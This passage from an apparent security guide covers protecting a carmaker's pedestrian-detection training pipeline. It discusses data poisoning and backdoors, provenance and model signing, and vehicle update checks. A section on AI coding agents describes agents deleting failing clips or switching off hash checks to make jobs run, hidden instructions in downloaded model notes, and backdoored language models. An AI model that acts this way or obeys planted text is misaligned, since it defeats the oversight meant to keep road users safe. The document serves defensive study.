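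The figure of 250 does not transfer to driving. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a text trigger looks the same every time. A physical trigger looks different to a camera depending on distance, angle and light, so a detector may need more examples to learn it. Language models also learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish, while a carmaker collects much of its own data. The driving experiments above don't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters, because Liu and colleagues quadrupled both at once.

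A carmaker should still plan for the possibility that a small fixed number of poisoned clips is enough. Suppose version 9 trains on 2 million clips. If an attacker needs to poison 0.5% of them, or 10,000 clips, an inspector who looks at a random 1% of the dataset will see about 100 poisoned clips. If the attacker needs only 250, the inspector will see two or three and may not recognise them. If 16 are enough, the inspector will miss all of them about 85% of the time. Random inspection is therefore a weak defence, and the carmaker has to prevent attackers from easily inserting even a few clips.

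### Keeping false data out of the dataset

Each car should sign its clips before uploading them, with a private key that stays in its HSM. The server can then reject anything that did not come from one of the maker's cars. This stops an outsider from uploading invented clips, but it doesn't stop someone from staging a scene. Parsons and Li assume an attacker who leaves an object in a public place where data-collection vehicles will pass, and a genuine car would record the object and sign the clip. The maker can limit the damage by capping how many clips it accepts from any one car, street or day. If false data gets through, it will show in the mix of clips, for example as one junction that appears far too often or a car that seems to upload from two cities within an hour.

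Checks on the labelling contractor address the most serious path in the worked risk assessment, where an employee changes labels. The maker can hide clips with known answers in each batch and send a sample to a second contractor. These checks catch careless work and large-scale fraud, but they have the same weakness as random inspection when only a few hundred labels are altered.

The maker can, however, use a computer to check every label, by running version 8 over the whole dataset and listing the clips where it detects a pedestrian and the label has none. Human reviewers then look at those clips. The method is weakest for the night-time pedestrians that version 8 misses, so reviewers should give night clips extra attention. A dishonest labeller is likely to stand out because their labels differ from other people's in one direction, for example by repeatedly leaving out pedestrians near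 the same kind of object.

After accepting the data, the maker should freeze it as a numbered version. A computer hashes every clip and label file, lists the hashes, and then hashes the list. Before training begins, the training job recalculates all the hashes and stops if any differ. This prevents anyone from editing the data unnoticed after approval, and a failed comparison shows which file changed. The check can't catch clips that were false from the start, but the frozen version preserves the exact data behind each model for later investigation.

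The hash comparison has to be automatic. Gu and colleagues examined a popular public library of pretrained models and found one model whose download did not match its published hash. None of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. They also found 22 entries with no hash.

### Limiting what one account can change

Least-privilege access means that each person or program can reach only what its current task requires. A labeller can write labels for an assigned batch, but can't edit the images or reopen finished batches. A training engineer can read the approved dataset but not write to it. An attacker who steals one of these accounts can therefore reach only a small part of the pipeline. Permissions tend to accumulate as people change jobs, so the maker should look for accounts with access that has gone unused for months. A burst of refused requests from one account is more urgent,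 because the user may be trying to gain more access.

Separation of duties stops one person from carrying an attack through several stages. An engineer with access to both the data and the tests could poison the data and then remove any test that exposed the trigger. The carmaker gives data preparation, training, testing and release to different people, and makes sure that no administrator can take over all four unnoticed. The control has failed if one person's name appears at two stages for the same model, or if a team shares a login. Emergency access needs particular attention because people often grant it in a hurry and forget to withdraw it.

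A second person should review each change to data or code before it takes effect. A reviewer can't check 40,000 new labels one by one, so they need a summary of how many pedestrian labels the change adds or removes, which clips it affects and who requested it, along with a sample to inspect. This review makes it harder for an insider to make a targeted change unnoticed, though a clean-label attack could still pass.

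Code review helps guard against a different attack, in which the attacker builds a backdoor into the model's structure as a hidden branch of the calculation. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys these backdoors. Checking the training clips would not reveal them, but a reviewer may notice the extra branch in the code. When a review process has stopped working, the approval times usually show it. The second signature adds little if reviewers approve large changes within seconds, or if the same two people always approve each other's work.

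### Protecting the training job and its ingredients

Each training job should run in a fresh environment that has read-only access to the approved data, has no open internet connection, and is deleted when the job ends. Deleting the environment prevents an intruder from leaving altered software behind for the next job. Without an open internet connection, a malicious code library cannot fetch instructions or send out data.

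Isolation matters most on rented computers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes how researchers at the security company Wiz tested two AI hosting services. They reached customers' private files at SAP through badly configured shared systems, and gained unauthorised access to public and private models at Hugging Face. Running everything on the carmaker's own computers removes the risk from other customers, but not from the carmaker's staff or an intruder on its network. Signs of trouble include a job that tries to connect to outside systems, or one that gives clearly different results when the carmaker repeats it elsewhere with the same inputs.

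The job also loads material from outside, including code libraries and often a pretrained model. To test whether a backdoor in such a model survives retraining, Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their poisoned US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on unmarked signs, compared with 72.7% for a model retrained from a clean detector. On signs marked with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean model. Amplifying the parts of the network that responded to the trigger lowered the score on marked signs to 45.1%, but also lowered the score on unmarked signs by about 7 points. The backdoor was weaker and less specific than the original, but clean retraining had not removed it. A backdoor could also persist between the company's own versions, because version 8 is the pretrained model for version 9.

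Outside sources can also change after the carmaker has approved them. Public datasets are sometimes spread over many websites, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired web address and replace the files there. The carmaker should therefore download each library, dataset and model once, record its hash, scan it and use only its own stored copy. Automotive IQ recommends building such scans into the systems that assemble software, along with a list of every component. A scan can find known flaws in code and malicious code hidden in a model file, but not a backdoor in the weights. Warning signs include a file that changes while its version number stays the same and a library that appears in the training job but not on the approved list.

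Finally, the maker needs logs that nobody can alter undetected. Each log entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate the hashes, so the system should also send a copy of each entry to a separate computer that the training team cannot modify. The logs don't prevent an attack, but they keep the attacker from hiding who changed which file. The maker can detect tampering by checking for a broken chain, a gap in the timestamps, or a difference between the two copies. The logs also supply much of the evidence for a provenance attestation, a signed record of how the maker produced the model.

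### Insiders and AI coding agents

An insider already has a valid login and knows how the systems work. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code. Few details are public, but the case suggests that even a junior employee could do serious harm. Their other examples concern theft, including former Tesla engineers accused of taking Autopilot code to a new employer. These cases are relevant because someone with enough access to copy a model may also be able to alter it.

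Apple's Private Cloud Compute has been cited as a design that reduces the risk of unauthorised changes. Apple regularly refreshes the computing environment, which removes such changes, and continuously verifies every user instead of trusting anyone already on the network. An insider could still do harm using only the permissions their job requires. Two insiders could also defeat the review process by approving each other's changes, so the carmaker should assign reviewers instead of letting staff choose them.

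AI coding agents, which use language models to edit files and run commands, pose a similar problem. A training team might use them to clean datasets, write training code or repair failed jobs. An agent often works under the account of the engineer who started it, so it can change anything the engineer can, and the log records its changes under the engineer's name.

An agent can do damage without an attacker. If an engineer tells it to get a failing job to run, it might delete the clips that cause the error or switch off the hash comparison. An outsider could also hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as the notes that come with a downloaded model. The agent's language model could contain a backdoor too. Souly and colleagues did not test agents, but they suggest future work on backdoors that make agents act maliciously in specific contexts.

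The carmaker can apply the insider controls to AI agents with a few additions. Each agent needs its own account, so that the log separates its changes from the engineer's. It should work on a copy of the code or data, and a person who did not assign the task should approve the result. It should have no access to the logs, the final test data or the signing system. A second agent should not count as the second reviewer, particularly if it uses the same language model, because the same hidden text could mislead both.

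Review is difficult in practice because an agent can propose more changes in an afternoon than a reviewer can read in a week, and a tired reviewer will approve them unread. It helps to limit the size of each change and to automatically reject any change to a test or security check that the task didn't call for.

### Searching the data and the model for backdoors

If the access controls fail, the maker can look for tampering in three main ways: filtering the data, searching the model for a trigger, or comparing the model with one trained on clean data.

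Data filters look for examples that don't fit. A common type runs each example through a model, records the model's internal numbers and looks for a small group that differs from the rest of its class. Filters have a good chance of catching examples with wrong labels, because the picture and the label disagree. Parsons and Li argue that clean-label attacks on driving scenes, where the labels are correct, are much harder to filter. The trigger takes up a small part of a scene full of normal objects, so its effect on the numbers is diluted. Most filters also expect one label per image, whereas a driving scene has many. A search for the unusually bright laser returns that a reflective trigger would produce would also pick up ordinary traffic signs. Parsons and Li did not test these arguments by running the filters against their attack.

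Trigger search tests a finished model for a pattern that, when added to many different images, makes the model fail in the same way. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the IARPA programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger. A faster alternative checks the weights for unusual statistics without running the model, but it is much less effective on large, complex models.

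Researchers often measure how well a method detects backdoored models by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The programme recorded scores of 0.96 and 0.93 for object detectors.

Results that good depend on the attack matching the search method's assumptions. For *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 288 object detectors, 216 of them with backdoors that affected the whole scene at once. ODSCAN, an existing trigger search, found none of the 216. It assumes that a small patch of one colour turns one kind of object into another, and these attacks worked differently. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* notes that attackers can also design a backdoor to evade trigger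 search. It also reports near-perfect results for a newer search method that needs very few clean images, so neither attackers nor defenders have a settled advantage.

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to detect backdoored models without guessing what the trigger is. An object detector first produces many rough predictions and then discards most of them. In a clean model, the mix of cars, people and other classes among these rough predictions stays close to the mix in the training data. In their backdoored models, the mix shifted, even on images without a trigger. The method classified about 97% of the 288 models correctly.

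That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off between clean and suspicious that worked best on the same models. Even with that advantage, the method missed 3 of the 18 backdoored models in its weakest settings. On 360 further models, with other attacks and designs, its average AUROC fell to 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. It wrongly flagged at most one of the 18 clean models in any of the main settings. At that rate, a carmaker that trained 50 candidate models a year would needlessly investigate two or three clean ones. That extra work is manageable, and the missed backdoors are a much bigger concern.

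Even better scanning tools may miss some backdoors. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) notes that cryptographic methods can produce backdoors that no practical amount of computing can detect, so a clean scan can never prove that a model is safe. The driving experiments used simpler attacks than these.

Comparison with a clean retrain takes the most work. The maker trains a second model on separate computers, using only data whose history it trusts, and runs both models on the same images. In the experiment with the vanishing rider, the poisoned version had a failure rate of 86.2% when the rider appeared, compared with 12.5% for the clean version. Without the rider, the poisoned version scored slightly better than the clean one, so the comparison depends on having images that contain the trigger.

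The best place to look for such images is in the data that the maker left out of the clean retrain. If someone removed the labels from certain pedestrians, the clean model will probably detect people in clips where both the labels and the suspect model show none. A clean-label attack produces no such disagreement. The planner tests in *ContinualDrive* showed that ordinary retraining also changes behaviour, in both harmless and harmful ways, so reviewers will have to sort through many differences unrelated to an attack. Road trials, like the comparison, can miss an attack when its trigger is absent. If the attacker keeps the trigger off the road during a staged rollout, the first cars to receive version 9 will report nothing unusual.

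A positive result does not prove sabotage either. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, shortcuts they learn from untampered data, such as connecting cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts too. The carmaker's logs and dataset versions can help it find out whether anyone interfered.

Repairing the model is riskier than replacing it. Removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues, and traces of the backdoor can survive an apparently successful repair. The carmaker should discard version 9 and retrain from weights and data that predate the suspicious change. If the same clips also went into version 8, it has to use weights and data from before the clips were first added.

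## Signing the model and recording how it was made

To retrain from weights and clips that predate a suspicious change, the carmaker has to know which clips went into which weights. File names and people's memories are poor evidence after an intrusion. The carmaker needs a signed record of every step that produced version 9, along with a signature on the finished package that 400,000 cars can check.

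### Signing a model, step by step

A model release is a set of files, such as the weights, the supporting code and the sensor calibrations. If the carmaker signed each file separately, an attacker could combine version 9's weights with version 8's calibrations, and both files would pass the signature check because both signatures are genuine. A single signature over the whole set prevents this.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works for any type or size of model. Signing and checking take four steps:

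1. The signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key.
3. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay exactly as they were.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

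If someone changes one digit in a calibration file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they also change the hash in the manifest, the manifest's signature no longer verifies. The recipient should also reject any file the manifest doesn't list, because the software that loads the model might run it.

The recipient must also specify whose signature it expects. An impostor can properly sign its own altered copy of a model, and a program that accepts any valid signature would accept that copy. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, describes several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that offered Meta's Llama models. One was Meta's, and others belonged to security researchers who wanted to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who published a model.

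OMS is in use but still changing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. Version 1.1 followed that October, and in July 2026 Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The model-sharing site Kaggle has built signing into its uploads. Maruseac still describes automatic signature checks in PyTorch and other model-loading tools as a possible future step, so for now a training team has to add the check itself.

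The first stable release also caused compatibility problems for early users, who had adopted one of several trial formats. A training team can handle such problems by updating its tools, but they are harder to handle in a car that has to read signatures for 15 years. The carmaker could therefore use OMS for the files inside its own pipeline and sign the final package in whatever format the car's update system already reads.

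### Signing without a stored key

Anyone who signs with a long-lived private key has to guard it for as long as others trust it. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, offers an alternative called keyless signing, which Maruseac recommends for models. The signing program still creates a key pair, but only for temporary use. The signer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the temporary key to that account. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key. Sigstore also records the event in Rekor, a log designed so that nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed.

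This leaves no long-lived key for an attacker to steal, but anyone who takes over the account, or the automated job that uses it, can sign as the carmaker. The carmaker could spot such a signature in the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a monitoring tool that notifies developers of new signatures for their packages. An alert about a signature that nobody at the carmaker requested would help only if it came before the update went out, so the carmaker should wait between signing and release.

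A public log also lets competitors see when the carmaker signs something. To avoid this, the carmaker can run a private instance of Sigstore, which the signing software has supported since version 1.1, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). Somebody outside the administrators' team should then keep a second copy of the private log, as with the training logs.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that costs less to run. *Rekor Evolution* explains that the public service still uses the old version by default because the new one would break existing software that relies on the log. For the cars, the simpler arrangement is still a long-lived signing key whose public half the maker installs at the factory.

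### Every converted file needs its own tests and signature

The cars run converted weights, and different chips can need different conversions. Suppose 250,000 of the example cars have an older camera computer that needs 8-bit weights, and the other 150,000 have a newer one that runs 16-bit weights. The carmaker then has to convert version 9 twice. If the 8-bit format stores numbers in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.2371 becomes 0.24, so a signature on the original weights does not match the converted file.

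Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that every round of further training, quantization or pruning (which removes less important weights) requires a new hash and a new signature. This matters when models pass between companies. In one worked example, NVIDIA pruned a dashcam model and then signed it. A carmaker that downloads the model can check that it is NVIDIA's. If the carmaker then retrains or quantizes it, NVIDIA's signature no longer matches, so the carmaker has to sign the new version and record which model it started from.

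An attacker can also prepare weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them, so tests on the original weights would miss the attack. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif cites a research demonstration of this "quantization poisoning".

The safest order is to convert the weights, assemble the package, test that package on the chip that will run it, and then sign the same package. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a description file after the tests and rebuilds the package, the new package has a different hash and no test results, even if the weights are identical. Rebuilding from unchanged inputs can also produce different bytes, for example because a tool writes the date into the file. The carmaker should therefore store the package it tested, sign that stored copy, and retest any rebuilt package.

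### Recording each step with in-toto and SLSA

A signature on the package covers the finished files but not the steps that produced them. The carmaker can document those steps with in-toto, a framework for recording what happens at each stage of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which is a claim about that file. The claim might be, for example, that a certain training system produced the weights from a certain dataset. A signed wrapper around the statement shows who made the claim. OMS uses the same structure for its manifests.

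A record is only as reliable as the system that writes it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades those systems. SLSA's *Build* sets out its levels for the build process, in which a computer turns source files into a finished product:

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation |
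| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added a track for how people write, review and manage source code. The specification was written for ordinary software, but a carmaker can treat each training or conversion job as a build. An OpenSSF group is working out how to apply SLSA to models, which usually go through more steps than ordinary software.

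The difference between levels 2 and 3 became important in May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a collection of open-source programming libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack. The attackers proposed a code change, which a badly configured job ran with the project's permissions. Their code then put altered files in a cache of reusable files that the release job also used. When the release job loaded those files, the malicious code copied a login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages.

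The malicious packages had valid provenance records, which named the correct project, build platform and release job because the attack took place inside that job. The build service met level 2, which does not require jobs to be isolated from each other. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one job from planting files in another's cache and to keep the platform's signing key out of the job's reach. SLSA concludes that a platform meeting level 3 would have blocked this route of attack.

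A carmaker could easily have the same weakness. Preparing millions of driving clips takes a long time, so teams often keep the prepared clips in a shared cache. If an experimental job can write to the cache that version 9's training job reads, anyone who controls the experiment can change version 9. The signed record would still list the approved dataset and training system.

The TanStack attack also left evidence outside the provenance records, since both release jobs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A carmaker can require every job behind a release to have finished successfully, which takes almost no effort.

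### The chain for version 9

The table follows the package for the older camera computer. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Who signs the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the dataset | Approved clips and labels | Dataset d1a7 | Data system |
| Train | Dataset d1a7, version 8 weights 80c2, training code 5be9 | Weights 9f30 | Training platform |
| Convert to 8 bits | Weights 9f30, conversion tool c6d8 | Converted weights 41ee | Conversion platform |
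| Package | Converted weights 41ee, camera code 3d75, calibrations a208 | Package e952 | Packaging system |
| Test | Package e952, test set 77b1 | Pass for package e952 | Test system |
| Release | Package e952 and the five records above | Signature on e952 | Release key |

Before anyone can use the release key, a program checks the whole chain. It confirms that the expected system signed each record and that each input matches either the output of an earlier step or an entry on a list of approved files. It also confirms that the package awaiting release is the one that passed the tests.

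Suppose an intruder gets into the storage between conversion and packaging and replaces the converted weights, 41ee, with a backdoored file, b03d. The packaging system builds package 6a1f from b03d, and 6a1f passes testing because none of the test images contains the trigger. All five records now have valid signatures, and the tested package is the one awaiting release. The release check still fails because the packaging record lists b03d as its input instead of 41ee, the output listed in the conversion record, and no record shows where b03d came from.

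The intruder could edit the conversion record to show b03d, but that would invalidate the record's signature. Signing a new record would require the conversion platform's key. An intruder who took over the platform could make b03d appear to be its genuine output, and every comparison would then succeed.

The release check must reject any package that lacks a required record. If it only looked for failed tests, it would approve a package whose failed test record had been deleted. OpenSSF faces a similar problem in its plans for OMS version 2, which would put all of a model's signed records in one file to avoid having many separate ones. The initial proposal gave each record one line, and Maruseac acknowledges that someone could delete a line.

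Cars don't need to check this whole chain. SLSA describes a verification summary, in which a trusted checker examines all the records and signs one statement of the result. A car can rely on the release signature in the same way, provided that the release key can be used to sign only models whose records have passed the check.

The records are also useful after a release. If the carmaker discovers that some clips in dataset d1a7 were false, it can search the records for every model that used the dataset, including later models that started from version 9's weights. OpenSSF's GUAC tool can run this kind of search. Without the records, the carmaker would have to work out which models were affected from old job settings and emails.

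### How much time the checks take

Hashing has to read every byte of a model, but it is fast enough that a training team has no reason to skip it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a conventional processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. The model occupied about 8.6 gigabytes. At the same speed, a one-gigabyte vehicle package would take about three seconds.

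Datasets take longer to check. If the example carmaker's 2 million clips average 20 megabytes each, they total 40 terabytes, and one processor working at that speed would need about 33 hours. The carmaker can divide the work among many machines, but a team under pressure may still be tempted to check the data once and trust it from then on.

*Sentry* moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that does the training. It splits a model into blocks, hashes thousands of them at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Its largest speed-up over the CPU was 269 times, with the SHA-3 hash function. With the more common SHA-256, the speed-up was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times on the main test GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. Signing the finished record took 8.94 milliseconds. The most efficient design needed only 54 megabytes of extra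 memory for GPT2-XL.

For datasets, *Sentry* hashes each example separately and adds up the results. The total is the same in any order, so a training job can check the data while reading it in random order. In tests with small batches, this check took 13% of the total data-loading time for images and 5% for text, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so these shares might be quite different for driving video. The total is complete only after the job has read the whole dataset. If a clip was altered, the model has already trained on it by then, and the carmaker has to discard that run.

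*Sentry* copies the private signing key into the GPU's memory and signs there, which would be a poor fit for a carmaker's releases. The carmaker could use *Sentry*'s fast hashing and send the hash to an HSM for signing, since a few extra milliseconds don't matter for a file it signs once.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, are more concerned with very large models and with the time between checking a model and using it. If a CPU checks the weights and then copies them to a GPU, an attacker may be able to change them on the way. Hashing the weights on the GPU shortens that time. They report that it also cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, since the connection they describe carries 32 gigabytes a second and would need about three seconds just to move the file. Their design does not yet protect the check itself from tampering. That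 protection depends on a future Intel technology for secure links between CPUs and GPUs.

Neither system is essential for a pedestrian detector, which is tiny by comparison. They would help most on the training servers, where the carmaker could check data and saved weights every time a job loads them.

### Keeping the signing keys safe

The security of signing depends on who can use the keys. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes an attack that put signing keys within an attacker's reach. Malware infected two employees' computers and stole login details from code repositories those employees could open. Some of the repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps within a month. Quartz (2026) had reported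 a similar exposure weeks earlier, through a different tampered library.

In addition to checking an app's signature, macOS checks whether Apple has notarized it, and OpenAI worked to block new notarizations under the old certificate. macOS would therefore have blocked a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. A car that accepts any package with the maker's signature has no second check, so a stolen release key is more dangerous for a carmaker.

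An HSM would have prevented this kind of exposure, because it keeps the key out of code repositories. OMS has supported the usual HSM interface, PKCS #11, since version 1.1. But an intruder who controls a computer that is allowed to send requests to the HSM can get a valid signature on a malicious package without copying the key. The HSM therefore has to reject requests that lack the necessary approvals.

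Carmakers can limit the damage further by using different keys for different purposes. A root key, used only to approve or withdraw working keys, stays in an HSM that has no network connection and is locked in a safe. The working key that signs releases has to be easier to reach, so it is more exposed, but the carmaker can use the root key to replace it. Uptane, an update security framework for vehicles, divides these powers among several roles.

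For the most important keys, the carmaker can require signatures from two of three people, each with a separate key. Suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. An attacker needs at least two:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

Requiring two of three signatures puts the chance of forgery at about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. Requiring all three would cut it to 0.0001%, but then losing any one key would stop the carmaker from signing. If each key also had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of being unable to sign would be about 3% with all three required and about 0.03% with two of three.

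These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the keys are compromised independently. The three people probably work for the same company, use the same kind of laptop and keep their keys on the same model of device. One administrator may be able to reset all their accounts. If there is a 0.5% chance that a single event exposes all three keys, the chance of forgery rises to about 0.53%, nearly 18 times the calculated figure. It would be better to give one key to someone in a different department, with a different brand of device and a different account administrator, than to buy a fourth key of the same kind, which would hardly help.

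An attacker might not need to steal any keys. If all three approvers rely on one web page that shows version 9 as tested and ready, an intruder who controls the page can get them to sign a different package. Each approver should compare the hash on their signing device with the hash in the test report, obtained from a separate system. The check takes a minute or two, and people will skip it if the carmaker asks them to approve dozens of minor releases a week.

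### Signatures for cars that last 15 years

A car sold in 2027 may still be on the road in 2042, so the method used to sign its updates may need to stay secure for 15 years. Many systems today use a signature method called ECDSA, which is secure because nobody can practically calculate the private key from the public one. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do that calculation. The public key is in every car, so an attacker with such a computer could work out the private key and sign updates as the carmaker without breaking into the company.

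Forecasts of when a quantum computer will be able to break ECDSA vary widely. The threat to signatures is less immediate than the threat to encrypted messages, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later but gains nothing by recording signatures. But if cars still accept updates signed only with ECDSA when such a computer exists, and the maker can't change that, they will accept forged updates for as long as they are in use.

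Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Two of the main options are ML-DSA and LMS. ML-DSA is used in much the same way as current methods, but its smallest standard signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the common form of ECDSA. The extra size makes no practical difference to a one-gigabyte package, but it could matter for short messages between small ECUs.

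LMS relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. But each signature uses up a one-time key, and using the same key twice can let an attacker forge signatures. An HSM restored from last month's backup might reuse keys, because the backup has no record of those used since. LMS could suit a root key that signs a few times a year, as long as the carmaker carefully tracks which one-time keys have been used.

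General-purpose signing tools have only partly moved to post-quantum signatures. Most of Sigstore uses one fixed form of ECDSA, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). Trail of Bits has made the signing method configurable in several Sigstore components and has written LMS and ML-DSA code to show that the new design can support them. Sigstore expects the switch to break existing client software.

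A carmaker can design a new car to require two signatures on every update, one from ECDSA and one from a post-quantum method. An attacker would then have to defeat both, so the car is still protected if somebody finds a flaw in the newer method. The carmaker can add the second check to the 400,000 cars already on the road by sending an update, but only while the first signature is still trustworthy. Some cars may keep their earliest start-up code, including its signature check, in memory that nobody can rewrite. An update can't change that code, so carmakers have to choose that check before they build the car.

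### What a signature proves

A valid signature on package e952 proves that someone able to use the release key approved exactly that file and that nobody has changed it since. It identifies the carmaker as the approver only if the carmaker has kept control of its key. It does not prove that version 9 is safe, that its training clips were genuine or that the tests were adequate. It also does not prove that version 9 is the newest, because version 8 has a valid signature too.

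The best-known example of this limit is the attack discovered in 2020 on SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software. According to SLSA, the attackers compromised the system that built the software and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Customers' signature checks correctly passed, because the update came from SolarWinds and nobody had altered it after signing. Reviewing the company's stored source code would not have revealed the malicious code either, because it was added during the build.

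The equivalent for the example carmaker would be malware on the conversion platform that changes a few weights during each conversion. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the dataset, the training code or the original weights. The conversion record would list the altered file as the platform's genuine output, and the carmaker would sign it.

SLSA's higher levels make it harder, but not impossible, for an attacker to get into the build platform and stay there. To detect such an attack, the carmaker can convert the model a second time on a separate platform with different administrators and compare the two hashes. If the conversion is repeatable, an implant on one platform would make the hashes differ. Engineers can often make it repeatable by fixing the tool's version and settings and removing dates from the output. Training is hard to check this way because random choices and differences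 between chips usually lead to slightly different weights.

The two platforms would still produce matching results if both used the same corrupted tool from the chip supplier. To check for this, the carmaker can run the original and converted models on the same images and examine the cases where their outputs differ most. Quantization causes many small differences in confidence, but if the original clearly detects a pedestrian that the converted model misses, the carmaker needs to find out why before anyone signs the package.

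## Delivering the update and checking it in the vehicle

The carmaker has now tested and signed package e952, which contains version 9 for the 250,000 cars with the older camera computer. A car that checked only the signature would reject a tampered copy. But an intruder on the update server could send the car version 8, which also has a valid signature, or tell it that no update exists. The car therefore also has to check that an update is current and meant for it.

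Uptane is an open standard for delivering vehicle software, designed to limit the damage when attackers steal a key or take over a server. The current version is 2.1.0, which Uptane's *Changelog* (2023) dates to June 2023. The standard has no official software, so each carmaker or supplier builds its own or adapts someone else's.

Those versions vary in quality. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) reported that the version going into Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system used by Toyota, Ford and several other makers, left out core parts of the standard, including some of the checks described below.

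### Two repositories and four roles

Uptane splits the update server into two repositories. One of them, the Image repository, stores the approved packages and a signed list of them. People run it and sign the list with offline keys, which an intruder on the server cannot reach. Manual signing is slow, but the list is expected to change only every two weeks or every month, according to Uptane's best-practice guide.

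The Director repository decides which package each car should install. It keeps a database of the cars and their ECUs and signs new instructions whenever a car asks for them. Because it has to sign automatically, its keys are online, where they are much easier to steal. A car that follows the full procedure installs a package only if both repositories list it.

Each repository signs four kinds of metadata, which are small files that describe the packages. Uptane assigns each kind to a separate role with its own keys:

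- **Root** lists the public keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs. The carmaker uses it to replace a stolen key.
- **Targets** lists the name, size and hashes of each package. The Director's version also names the ECU that should install it.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version number of every Targets file, so that an attacker cannot combine lists from different dates.
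- **Timestamp** identifies the latest Snapshot file. Cars use it to find out whether anything has changed.

Every one of these files has its own version number and an expiry date.

The carmaker can also let others sign entries in the Image repository's list. For example, it could let a camera supplier sign packages only for the supplier's own hardware. It can also require several parties to sign the same entry. The example carmaker could require signatures from both its packaging team and its test team before any car would accept e952.

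### Following version 9 through the checks

A Primary ECU communicates with the repositories and passes updates on to Secondary ECUs. In the example cars, the Primary is the gateway computer, which has the mobile connection, and the camera computer is a Secondary.

An update begins with a report from the car. Each ECU signs a statement of the software it is running, the latest time it can verify and any attack it has detected. It also includes a number that changes every time, so the Director can detect a replayed statement. The gateway collects the statements in a signed vehicle version manifest and sends it to the Director. The manifest shows that the camera computer still runs version 8, and the Director works out which packages are compatible with the rest of the car. It then signs metadata instructing the camera computer to install e952.

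The gateway gets the current time from a source it can authenticate, then starts checking the update. The table follows the detailed procedure in version 1.2 of Uptane's standard. Later versions made a few design changes but mostly clarified the wording, according to Uptane's list of releases.

| What the car examines | What has to be true | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Enough keys from both the old and the new Root file signed it; its number is exactly one higher; it has not expired | An attacker substituting their own keys |
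| Timestamp | The signature is valid; the number is no lower than before; it has not expired | Replaying old metadata |
| Snapshot | It matches the Timestamp file; no Targets file has disappeared or gone back a version | Combining lists from different dates |
| Targets | It matches the Snapshot file; the signature is valid; it has not expired; the Director's list names only ECUs that are in this car, each once | False or outdated instructions |
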